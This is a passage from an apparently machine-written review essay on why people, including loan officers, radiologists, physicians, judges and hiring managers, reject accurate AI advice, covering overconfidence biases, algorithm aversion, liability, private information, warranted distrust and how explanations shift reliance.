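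Kappes and colleagues used human partners, so applying their result to AI is an inference. Studies of AI support the broader idea that people resist advice that conflicts with their beliefs. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites evidence that people with stronger prior opinions are less willing to accept an algorithm's advice. de Brito Duarte and Campos cite research suggesting that people may focus on the parts of an explanation that confirm what they think. Bove, Laugel and colleagues write in *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) that people may even doubt an accurate prediction because the explanation contradicts what they know, as happened in a study of insurance fraud.

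Yaniv found a related pattern with human advice. Among more knowledgeable participants, the weight of advice fell from 0.33 when the advice was close to their own estimate to 0.17 when it was far away. Some of that caution is reasonable. If the officer values a house at £200,000 and the AI values it at £900,000, one of the estimates is probably badly wrong. But the gap alone doesn't show which one, and Yaniv suggests that knowledgeable people tend to blame the adviser.

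### Choice-supportive memory

Confirmation bias affects how people treat new evidence, while choice-supportive memory affects how they remember the evidence they already had. People remember the option they chose as better than it seemed at the time, and the options they rejected as worse. A loan officer who turns down an applicant on Monday may, by Thursday, remember his missed payments and forget his steady job. If the AI's advice reaches her then, she will compare it with a more one-sided version of the file than the one she read.

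The bias should therefore lead people to reject more good advice when it arrives later, unless they reread the facts. Its effect on AI advice is inferred from research on ordinary choices. Most experiments on AI advice would test it poorly because the advice follows within moments, leaving participants little time to forget anything. To detect it, researchers could vary the delay and ask people to recall the facts of the case before they see the advice.

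### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil described this illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. In their experiments, people rated their understanding of everyday devices, tried to write out how the devices worked, and then lowered their ratings.

The illusion of understanding can lead people to reject advice or to accept it too readily, depending on what they think they understand. A loan officer who overrates her grasp of why borrowers default will see little need for the AI's help and will reject more of it. If she overrates her grasp of the AI itself, she may accept its advice too readily. Bove and colleagues list the illusion among biases that cause overreliance, referring to people's understanding of the AI. But a false sense of understanding the AI could also lead to rejection. The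 officer might see "new client −12", decide she knows how the system works, and dismiss its advice on every new client.

Researchers have tested whether people have this illusion about AI, but not whether it leads them to reject good advice. Bove and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Chromik and colleagues, who found that people without technical training felt they understood a model from its explanations, but felt this less after the researchers examined their understanding. The study doesn't show whether the officer would accept more good advice after trying to explain why borrowers default.

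### How research on explainable AI groups these biases

Bertrand, Belloum and colleagues (2022), in *How Cognitive Biases Affect XAI-assisted Decision-making*, selected 37 papers from a set of 285 and sorted the biases in them by how they interact with explanations. Brand (2023), who summarised the review for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, counts 53 biases. The review describes four kinds of interaction:

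- Biases shape the design of explanations. People treat explaining as a conversation, for example, so designers may prefer interactive explanations.
- Biases distort the evaluation of explanations, as when participants' personal preferences affect how they rate a system.
- Explanations make some biases worse. People who don't want to work through a demanding explanation may rely on it too much or too little.
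- Explanations reduce some biases. They can temper inflated expectations that people had before they used a system.

This grouping is useful to designers, but it doesn't separate overreliance from underreliance, and it has no group for attachment to one's own answer. Bove and colleagues do separate biases that cause overreliance from those that cause underreliance. Their main example of the latter is negativity bias, in which people give more weight to bad news about a system than to good news. Negativity bias is an error in judging the AI, so it doesn't cover an overconfident officer, who misjudges herself.

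The table below covers the biases in how people judge themselves or their own answers, including the Dunning-Kruger effect and the forms of overconfidence that Moore and Healy distinguish.

| Bias | What people overvalue | Sign in the data | Evidence that it leads people to reject good AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimation | Their own score | Expected score above actual score, with a low RAIR | Suggestive: the main correlation is partly a product of how researchers grouped people |
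| Overplacement | Their rank compared with others or the AI | They rate themselves above a more accurate AI | Limited and mostly indirect |
| Overprecision | The certainty of a single judgment | High confidence in wrong first answers that they then keep | Moderate: several experiments with AI, mostly correlations |
| Dunning-Kruger effect | Their skill, when it is low | The least accurate people overestimate themselves most | Weak: the pattern is common, but its cause is disputed |
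| Egocentric discounting | Their own estimate | Weight of advice below what the adviser's accuracy deserves | Strong that it happens, including with AI; weaker on why |
| Anchoring on a first answer | A figure they have already stated | Less bias when they form no estimate first | Moderate for human advice, mostly inferred for AI |
| Confirmation bias after a choice | Evidence for their choice | The adviser's confidence matters only when the adviser agrees | Direct test with human partners, inferred for AI |
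| Choice-supportive memory | The remembered merits of their choice | Recall shifts towards the first answer, more so after a delay | Inferred |
| Illusion of explanatory depth | Their understanding | Self-rated understanding falls once they have to explain | Shown for understanding of AI; effect on rejection inferred, and it could go either way |

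## When professionals reject AI advice, and when they are right to

Most of the experiments described so far used students or online participants who had little experience with the task. A loan officer has years of practice, which could make her better at spotting the AI's mistakes or only more confident. Researchers began studying this question decades before modern AI, using simple formulas that many experts ignored.

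### Experts and simple formulas

Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, gave people a baseball quiz and then asked which of three players had won the Most Valuable Player award in each of 19 years. Participants saw each player's batting average, home runs, runs batted in and team standing. They also learned that they would get about 75% right if they always chose the player whose team had finished highest.

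People who scored low on the quiz followed this rule more often and picked more winners than people who scored high, even though the high scorers were more confident. If the high scorers had departed from the rule only when they knew something useful, they would have done at least as well as the low scorers. But knowledgeable people may also enjoy working out the answers for themselves, so the comparison doesn't show that confidence made them ignore the rule.

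Professionals have neglected useful formulas too. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, cite three examples:

- Doctors in one emergency room had an accurate formula for detecting acute heart disease. Once its use became voluntary, they applied it to 2.8% of patients.
- Only two of 91 auditors consistently used a formula that helped them rate bonds.
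- In a survey of American emergency physicians, 96% knew a simple rule for diagnosing ankle fractures, but only 31% said they used it always or most of the time.

These figures don't show why the professionals ignored the formulas. Some formulas take effort to use, and their benefits are hard to see in a single case. A doctor may accept that a formula is right for 87% of patients and she is right for 74%, but still not know which of them is right about the patient in front of her.

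Sieck and Arkes also describe a study by Whitecotton (1996) that did measure confidence. After a couple of practice trials, professional financial analysts rated their ability to forecast company earnings. The more confident they were, the less they relied on a decision aid afterwards. This is some of the most direct evidence about professionals, but it is correlational.

### An attempt to reduce overconfidence

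Sieck and Arkes tested whether overconfidence causes people to underuse a statistical equation by trying to make them less overconfident and checking whether they then used it more. Participants, mostly students, played lawyers predicting whether potential jurors thought a terminally ill patient should be allowed to end his or her own life. The "jurors" were real people who had answered a survey. Participants saw five facts about each one, such as age and religious attendance, made a prediction and stated their confidence in it. They could click a button to see the equation's prediction, which was right in about 74% of the cases in the experiment.

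In the first experiment, participants with access to the equation looked at its prediction in fewer than half of the cases. They were right about 65% of the time but felt about 76% sure. Afterwards, they estimated that when they disagreed with the equation, they had been right about half the time or more on average. The true figure was about a quarter.

Showing participants the correct answer after each case did not reduce their overconfidence. In a second experiment, a chart comparing participants' average confidence with their accuracy did not reduce it either. Some participants in that experiment also had to reflect regularly on how well they did when they disagreed with the equation. They later looked at the equation more often but were no less overconfident. Sieck and Arkes suggest that they had simply become used to it.

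The third experiment made the chart harder to ignore. After 60 cases without the equation, half of the 75 participants saw their accuracy and average confidence. They then had to enter both figures from memory and work out how far to adjust their confidence. All participants could use the equation for the next 60 cases.

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the equation's prediction | 48% of cases | 68% of cases |
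| Gave the same answer as the equation | 78% | 87% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 68% |
| Average confidence | 74% | 74% |
| Overconfidence | 10 points | 6 points |

The feedback made people use the equation more, which is the best evidence from these experiments that overconfidence causes underreliance. But average confidence was the same in both groups. Overconfidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy, fell because using the equation made people more accurate. The drop was therefore partly a result of greater reliance, so it can't by itself show why reliance increased.

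Sieck and Arkes had expected this. Participants who consulted the equation also saw its confidence level, which averaged about 75%, and may have adopted that figure. In a separate check without the equation, the same feedback lowered average confidence from 74.6% to 71.1%. Participants may therefore have first lost confidence, then regained it by consulting the equation. However, those who got the feedback still greatly overestimated how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation.

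### Radiologists and an AI that reads X-rays

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to examine chest X-rays of past patients and estimate the probability that each patient had various abnormalities. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's predictions, or both. Some radiologists read the same X-rays with and without the AI, so the researchers could measure how its advice changed their estimates.

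Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its advice moved the radiologists' probability estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their performance on average. The clinical history, which the AI never saw, reduced their average error by 4%.

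The average conceals gains and losses. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, and worse when it was uncertain. To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists combined the AI's advice with their own reading:

final log-odds = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds from own reading

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, and evidence from the AI is the amount by which its prediction should change them. Someone who combined the two correctly would have b and d equal to 1. The radiologists' b was 0.26 and their d was 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence far too little weight.

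Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance that a patient has an abnormality, which means odds of 1 to 4. The AI's prediction should multiply those odds by four, raising the chance to 50%. With the estimated weights, she raises it only to 30%.

The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality, and the radiologist puts this patient's chance at 50% while the AI puts it at 30%. On its own, the AI's 30% would be a reason for concern because it is three times the usual rate. But the radiologist has already considered much of what the AI detected. If 40% of patients with this pair of readings have the abnormality, she should lower her estimate to 40%. Instead, she counts the AI's prediction as new evidence and raises her estimate to about 59%.

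This second mistake explains how good information could make radiologists worse. If they had only underweighted the AI, its advice would have helped them less than it should have but would not have harmed them. So they relied too little on the AI in general but overreacted to some of its predictions.

Overconfidence in individual diagnoses doesn't fully explain the result, because the radiologists still gave the AI too little weight when the researchers corrected their stated probabilities to match how often they were right. Only 16% of the radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate, so most of them didn't distrust it. People's beliefs about their overall ability may matter more. Agarwal and colleagues cite Martin (2026), who found that people with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy tended to gain more from AI. Years of experience and accuracy without AI did not reliably predict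 who would benefit.

### Doctors and chatbots

In a trial from late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians up to six difficult cases each, based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as well as their usual reference sources, and the other half had only those sources. Specialists graded each physician's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

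| | Median score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with usual sources | 74% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 as well | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

Physicians with and without access to GPT-4 did not differ significantly in performance, but GPT-4 alone did significantly better than the physicians without it. Physicians could have ignored correct advice, but the trial didn't measure how often this happened, and it didn't record their first answers or their confidence. Physicians also had to write their own questions to the chatbot, whereas the researchers had refined theirs through repeated testing. A physician who asked about only one symptom might not have seen the diagnosis GPT-4 would have given for the whole case. Nine of the 25 physicians with access had used the chatbot at most once before.

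Later trials found larger benefits. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians decided how to manage five patient cases, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it.

The gain was much larger in a trial in Pakistan from December 2024 to May 2025, according to *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers led the trial, reports that physicians using a newer model, GPT-4o, scored 71% on average, compared with 43% for those using conventional online resources. All 58 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI and recognise its mistakes.

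Both groups received the training, so the trial shows that AI helped trained physicians but can't show whether untrained ones would have gained less. The physicians without AI also scored much lower than those in the American trial, so physicians in this trial may have had more room to improve. Comparing the two trials doesn't show whether the untrained physicians in the earlier one were overconfident.

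*Reasoning Enrichment With Feedback From IA in NEphrology Trial* (2025) describes a planned trial in kidney medicine that could help answer that question by testing whether suggestions from a GPT-5-class model change doctors' confidence as well as their accuracy.

### When people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

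In a task with two possible answers, a person makes the AI's results worse only by rejecting more of its right answers than its wrong ones. The loan officer did this with her 100 applications, correcting 8 of the AI's mistakes but rejecting 15 of its right answers.

The meta-analysis therefore fits the idea that people often reject good advice from a stronger AI. But they can do so without being overconfident. Someone who knows the AI is usually right may still try to catch its errors and override it in the wrong cases. Combinations of people and AI also did worse at making decisions than at creating content, where a person can improve part of the AI's work without rejecting all of it.

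### Overrides in hiring and bail

Decisions in experiments usually have no lasting consequences. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied real hiring at 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red by how promising they were, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. After firms introduced the test, new workers stayed in their jobs about 15% longer.

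Managers sometimes hired an applicant the test rated yellow when one rated green was available. Managers who made more of these exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner, even when they had similar applicants to choose from, so on average the exceptions made hiring worse. If managers had made them because they noticed something the test missed, the workers they chose should have done at least as well as those the test preferred.

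Bail decisions are harder to assess because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have committed a crime or missed his court date if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) dealt with this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* by comparing judges who differed in how readily they released defendants but had similar cases, because cases were assigned largely by chance.

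In one study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. These judges appeared to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to striking events.

Banning judges from overriding AI advice would improve most judges' decisions, but the court would lose what the best judges add. If the court allowed overrides, it would need to know which judges improve on the advice, and judges' own confidence might not be a good guide.

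### Which studies measured confidence

The hiring and bail studies are valuable because the decisions were real, but they show only that people overrode good advice, not why. The data can't distinguish a manager who overrates her own judgment from one who wants to hire a friend.

| Study | People | Was self-confidence measured? |
|---|---|---|
| Arkes and colleagues | People with different knowledge of baseball | Yes, in their performance on the task |
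| Whitecotton | Financial analysts | Yes, before the task |
| Sieck and Arkes | Mostly students | Yes, for each answer and after the task |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Radiologists | Indirectly, as a probability for each abnormality |
| Goh and colleagues | Physicians | No |
| Hoffman, Kahn and Li | Hiring managers | No, only overrides and later results |
| Angelova, Dobbie and Yang | Judges | No, only overrides and later results |

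The evidence linking rejection to measured overconfidence therefore comes mainly from students, while most studies of professionals did not measure confidence. Overconfidence could explain why the national security professionals in Logg and colleagues' experiment discounted advice, but so could several other factors.

### Algorithm aversion after an error

People may reject an AI because they have seen it make a mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do in their studies. Participants then bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own. The model made smaller errors than people did, but participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster.

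These experiments measured people's confidence in both the model and the human forecaster. Seeing the model make errors lowered people's confidence in it, while seeing the human make errors had less effect on their confidence in the human. People therefore judged the model more harshly, which they could do without overrating their own skill. Showing them the model's full record might help, but it would not help someone who simply overrates themselves.

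Aversion of this kind can't explain everything that Sieck and Arkes observed. In their third experiment, nobody saw the equation make a mistake, because participants never learned the correct answers. Those who got no feedback about their confidence still ignored the equation in about half of the cases. A general dislike of statistics may have contributed. In the first experiment, people with a better attitude towards statistics looked at the equation more often (a correlation of 0.54). The relationship was weaker in the second experiment and not significant in the third.

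### Liability and control

Professionals also have to answer for their decisions. A doctor may reject an AI's advice because she fears that a patient will sue her if she follows it and it turns out to be wrong. She might do this even when she believes the advice is correct, so improving her self-knowledge would not help.

The law doesn't always make rejection safer, though. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge doctors in hypothetical cases where a patient came to harm. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors more favourably if they had followed it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave doctors no similar protection. A doctor worried about a jury would therefore have reason to accept much of an AI's advice.

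Liability also can't be the main reason why radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave the AI too little weight, since they were reading old cases and could not harm a patient. The radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI confidently predicted that an abnormality was absent. This counts against a version of the liability explanation that the researchers considered, in which radiologists fear missing a disease and so raise their estimates on the AI's advice but refuse to lower them. In everyday practice, however, fear of a lawsuit could lead radiologists to give the AI even less weight.

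Some people want to make their own decisions. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that recommendations take control away from people, who cannot choose which options the system discusses. One of Sieck and Arkes's participants avoided the equation because "I did not want it to influence my decisions too much". Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, which also suggests that control matters.

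Overconfidence and a wish for control can both lead people to reject advice, but information affects them differently. An officer who wants to make every decision herself might keep rejecting advice after she learns that the AI is more accurate. Sieck and Arkes designed their experiments around this reasoning. If people had ignored the equation only to protect their independence or professional pride, feedback about their overconfidence should have had little effect, but in the third experiment it had a substantial effect.

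### Information the AI lacks

The best reason for a professional to overrule an AI is that she has relevant information that the AI lacks. Suppose the AI predicts that a loan applicant will repay, based on his steady job, but the loan officer has just read that his employer is closing. She should reject the advice even if the AI is usually much more accurate than she is.

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, tested how well people use such knowledge. Participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help and sometimes had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They tended to take a fixed weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, whether or not they knew something extra. Balakrishnan and colleagues call this naive advice weighting.

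Suppose a shop manager always gives equal weight to her own prediction and the algorithm's. For each of two products, the algorithm predicts 100 sales and she predicts 140. Her prediction for the first product accounts for a promotion missing from the algorithm's data, while her prediction for the second is based only on a hunch.

| | Algorithm | Manager's own prediction | Her final prediction | Best prediction |
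|---|---|---|---|---|
| She knows about a promotion | 100 | 140 | 120 | 140 |
| She has only a hunch | 100 | 140 | 120 | 100 |

The manager relies on the algorithm too much for the first product and too little for the second, though the average weight she gives it may look reasonable. In the experiment, this habit increased prediction errors by 20% to 61%. It doesn't require overconfidence, because she could know exactly how accurate she is on average and still fail to notice when her information is valuable.

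The radiologists may have failed in a similar way. When they saw the patient's clinical history, they had good reason to depart from the AI, because the history contained useful facts that the AI lacked. They had less reason to do so when they saw only the X-ray. Yet the AI's advice moved them towards its prediction by about the same amount in both cases.

Private information also explains why some overrides are good. The best judges in the bail study seem to have had it or used it well. But the hiring managers and most of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, so private information can't justify their overrides on average. They may have wrongly believed they had noticed something important. A manager who is impressed by a firm handshake has information the test lacks, but that information may not predict who will stay in the job. Overrating one's private information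 is a kind of overconfidence, and none of these field studies measured it.

### Warranted distrust

Distrust is warranted when the AI is likely to fail. Miller attributes underreliance to unwarranted distrust and links it to algorithm aversion. This explanation leaves out people who trust the AI but trust themselves more. It also makes it easy to forget that a professional who ignores an AI may have judged it correctly.

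Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested a tool that hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the records of one hospital system, the tool raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays but missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. About 88% of the patients it flagged did not have the condition. A nurse would usually have been right to give an alert little weight, though she should not have taken the lack of one as reassurance.

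Warranted distrust is most useful when it is specific. If the loan officer switched to the AI's answer half as often in every kind of disagreement, she would accept one wrong answer instead of two but only five useful corrections instead of ten, so she would get 69 applications right instead of 73. If she distrusted the AI only on self-employed applicants, where it often fails, and followed it on salaried ones, she would get 81 right.

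Peters and Visser argue that people need some distrust to catch an AI's mistakes. Lower trust would only make people rely on the AI less overall, whereas distrust can lead them to look for signs of a particular error. Peters and Visser cite psychological experiments in which distrust improved memory and creativity. In one, by Posten and Gino, people in a trusting state of mind accepted more misinformation. None of these findings shows that distrust helps people judge an AI's advice.

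Questionnaires can also hide the effects of distrust. The most common one for trust in automation has 12 statements, five of which measure distrust. Researchers often reverse the scores on those five and add them to the rest to get a single trust score. A later analysis found that the statements measured two related but separate attitudes. If the officer learned to be wary of the AI's advice on self-employed applicants and became more willing to use it on salaried ones, the two changes could cancel out in her score.

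In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had people classify images with advice from a simulated AI that became less accurate for part of the experiment. Participants told to remain sceptical and review each piece of advice did worse than those given neutral instructions. The sceptical participants were told to be wary in general, but not where the AI would fail.

Training people to recognise an AI's weaknesses gives them more information for judging its advice, but bad advice can still mislead them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training. They could choose whether to use a chatbot's recommendations. Those who received some wrong recommendations made less accurate diagnoses than those who received only correct ones.

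## How explanations change what people accept

A general warning about an AI's mistakes doesn't help the loan officer decide which advice to reject. Designers hope that seeing why the AI predicts default will help her accept the prediction when the reasons are good and reject it when they are bad. But most experiments have found that explanations make people accept more of the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong.

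### Evidence, persuasion and exposed flaws

An explanation can change what the officer accepts in three ways. It can give her evidence she can check, such as a missed payment she overlooked in the file. It can make the AI look competent, so she accepts more of its advice without examining the reasons. Or it can expose a flaw in the AI's reasoning, such as counting the applicant's student loan twice.

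In her batch of 100 applications, the AI alone was right about 25 and she alone was right about 10. The table uses invented figures for each kind of explanation to show how it might change her results.

| What the explanation does | RAIR | RSR | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.40 | 0.80 | 73 |
| Makes the AI look competent | 0.60 | 0.60 | 76 |
| Exposes flaws in wrong advice | 0.40 | 1.00 | 75 |
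| Gives evidence she can check | 0.80 | 0.90 | 84 |

An explanation that makes the AI look competent raises RAIR and lowers RSR. In this example, the officer corrects five more mistakes but gives up two right answers, so she does better overall without getting better at telling good advice from bad. An explanation that exposes flaws raises RSR, but it also lowers RAIR unless right advice comes with sound explanations. As Raees and Papangelis point out, an explanation can be wrong even when the prediction is right, because it oversimplifies or misdescribes how the AI reached its answer. The officer might then reject good advice because its explanation is flawed.

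To improve both rates, an explanation has to look different when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Suppose the officer judges advice only by whether the explanation convinces her. Let p be the share of explanations that convince her when only the AI is right, and q the share that convince her when only she is right. She switches in a share h of cases when convinced and a share l when not. Then

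RAIR + RSR = 1 + (p − q)(h − l)

If p and q are equal, RAIR and RSR sum to 1, the same as for someone who switches at random. If h is 0.9, l is 0.1 and 70% of explanations convince her whether the AI is right or wrong, her RAIR is 0.66 and her RSR is 0.34. If explanations convince her 90% of the time when the AI is right and 20% when it is wrong, her RAIR is 0.82 and her RSR is 0.74. An uninformative explanation could still help by prompting her to recheck the file, but then she would learn who was right from the file, not the explanation.

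### Explanations that raise acceptance either way

Many early studies found that explanations made people more accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87% and people with the AI 75%. In such a study, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy.

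Bansal and colleagues therefore used AIs about as accurate as their participants. People judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. About 100 people took part in each version of each task. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

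People who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence did better than either people or the AI alone. On the beer reviews, they got 89% right, compared with 82% for people alone. People who also saw an explanation got 88%. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. But on the book reviews, people who saw explanations did slightly better when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing them taught participants to rely on the AI less.

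People could learn little from the explanations for the logic questions, because the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every option in a similar tone and length. The AI's wrong answers therefore came with arguments much like those for its right ones. The AI's confidence was more useful. In each set of reviews, seven of its eight mistakes were among the 25 reviews it was less confident about.

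Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less with its uncertain advice, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. They may have rightly doubted the AI without knowing the answer themselves. In a sample of written comments, 138 participants said they had used the explanations, but only 17 said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning.

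Because participants saw the advice before they answered, the experiment can't measure RAIR or RSR. It shows that explanations increased acceptance, but not how many people would otherwise have kept a wrong first answer.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* isolates the effect of an AI model looking competent. Its 240 participants judged whether 16 used cars were overpriced, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. Some saw only the overall advice, while others also saw the model's separate verdicts from the photographs and from the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed, so agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right.

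| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Separate verdicts as well | 74.7% | 35.8% |
| No written explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Written explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |

The experiment varied the separate verdicts and the explanations independently, so the table compares the same participants in two ways. The separate verdicts changed behaviour only when they agreed, in which case people accepted more advice, both right and wrong. Written explanations also made people follow more right advice. The small drop in rejections of wrong advice could have been chance, but the experiment found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

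Participants in this experiment rejected the AI's advice in 30.5% of cases, and the advice was right in about two-thirds of those. Persuading people to accept more advice can help in such a setting, at least while the AI remains more accurate than the people it advises.

### A rise in RAIR without a clear fall in RSR

Schemmer and colleagues' experiment with hotel reviews tests underreliance more directly because they recorded participants' first answers. One group of 100 people saw only the AI's verdict. Another group of 99 also saw the words that had influenced the verdict most, coloured to show the direction and strength of each word's effect.

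| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| RSR | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The rise in RAIR was borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05), and RSR didn't change significantly. Schemmer and colleagues concluded that explanations had reduced underreliance and that people had not simply followed the AI more often. They suggest that the highlighted words taught people something about the task. They give the example of a child who has only seen big dogs and mistakes a small one for a rat. An AI that points to the animal's face gives the child a reason to change her mind that she can check by looking.

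The data fit this account but don't rule out persuasion. The test result for RSR is compatible with a true fall of about ten percentage points, which would be as large as the rise in RAIR. But explanations did not raise people's stated trust in the AI, which they might have done if their main effect was to make the AI look competent. Learning would also have been hard to detect in this task, because people who do barely better than chance know little that would help them judge whether a highlighted word is a good reason.

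### When checking is cheap

Even an explanation that can reveal whether the person or the AI is right won't help if checking it takes too long. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. People can do the task themselves, check the AI's answer or accept it unchecked. If checking takes about as much work as doing the task, an explanation gives them little reason to check.

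Five studies with 731 people in total tested this. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. One kind of explanation highlighted the AI's route. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could find the mistake.

In small and medium mazes, highlighted routes did not clearly change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, with 50 squares on each side, highlighted routes helped people accept fewer wrong suggestions and get more mazes right. Written directions ("left, up, right") described the same route but were laborious to follow, and were no better than no explanation. In a follow-up with 15 people, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion.

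People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents instead of one cent for each maze they solved correctly. In another study, people gave up more potential pay for an explanation when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to follow.

Vasconcelos and colleagues measured only overreliance. In principle, a highlighted route should also reduce underreliance, because an unbroken path to the exit proves that the AI is right. Someone who had chosen another exit could check the path and switch. But the studies did not record people's first answers, so they cannot test this, and the higher accuracy in large mazes could have come entirely from people catching the AI's mistakes.

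Few explanations amount to a proof, however. The loan officer can confirm that an applicant is new to the bank, but she can't tell from this whether he will repay. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that feature contributions such as SHAP give only a rough idea of how a model works and don't necessarily show whether a prediction is correct.

### Evidence and written explanations in fact-checking

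Fact-checking falls between mazes and loans in how easily people can check the AI's answer. They can compare its verdict with documents, but the documents may not settle the matter. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims each. For each claim, participants saw the AI's verdict and how certain the AI was, and they could open the two documents the verdict was based on. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

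One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI judged this false with 31% certainty. A third of the participants saw an explanation of the verdict, which was that the claim came from a misrepresented quotation. According to the original, a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less. Another third saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the rest saw only its verdict and certainty restated.

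| | Explained verdict | Explained uncertainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened all the documents | 57% | 55% | 83% |

People were much more willing to use correct verdicts than wrong ones, but the kind of explanation made no significant difference. The explanations made people less likely to open all the documents. Participants may have treated the explanations as summaries, which saved effort without detectably changing how well they used the advice.

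People most often named the documents as a source they had used in their decisions. Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helped people assess the AI whichever explanation they saw. That is plausible, but every group could open the documents, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them. Participants could also have used the AI's stated certainty or their own knowledge.

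The documents were probably easier to use because they appeared beside the verdict. In earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, people opened links about 10% to 28% of the time. In this study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. This fits the idea that people check more when checking takes less effort, although the tasks differed in other ways.

The results are weaker evidence about underreliance. People did more research on about 27% of the correct verdicts, but they hadn't given an initial answer. Doing more research also doesn't mean they thought the verdict was wrong, since a careful fact-checker might check even a verdict she expected to be right.

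### What people bring to an explanation

An explanation's effect also depends on what its reader already believes. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), people spoke their thoughts aloud while they made predictions with an AI. The researchers identified three kinds of intuition that shaped how people used its predictions and explanations:

- Intuition about the outcome, such as the officer's feeling that an applicant will repay.
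- Intuition about the features, such as her belief that a steady job matters more than a high income.
- Intuition about the AI's limits, such as her suspicion that it knows nothing about local employers.

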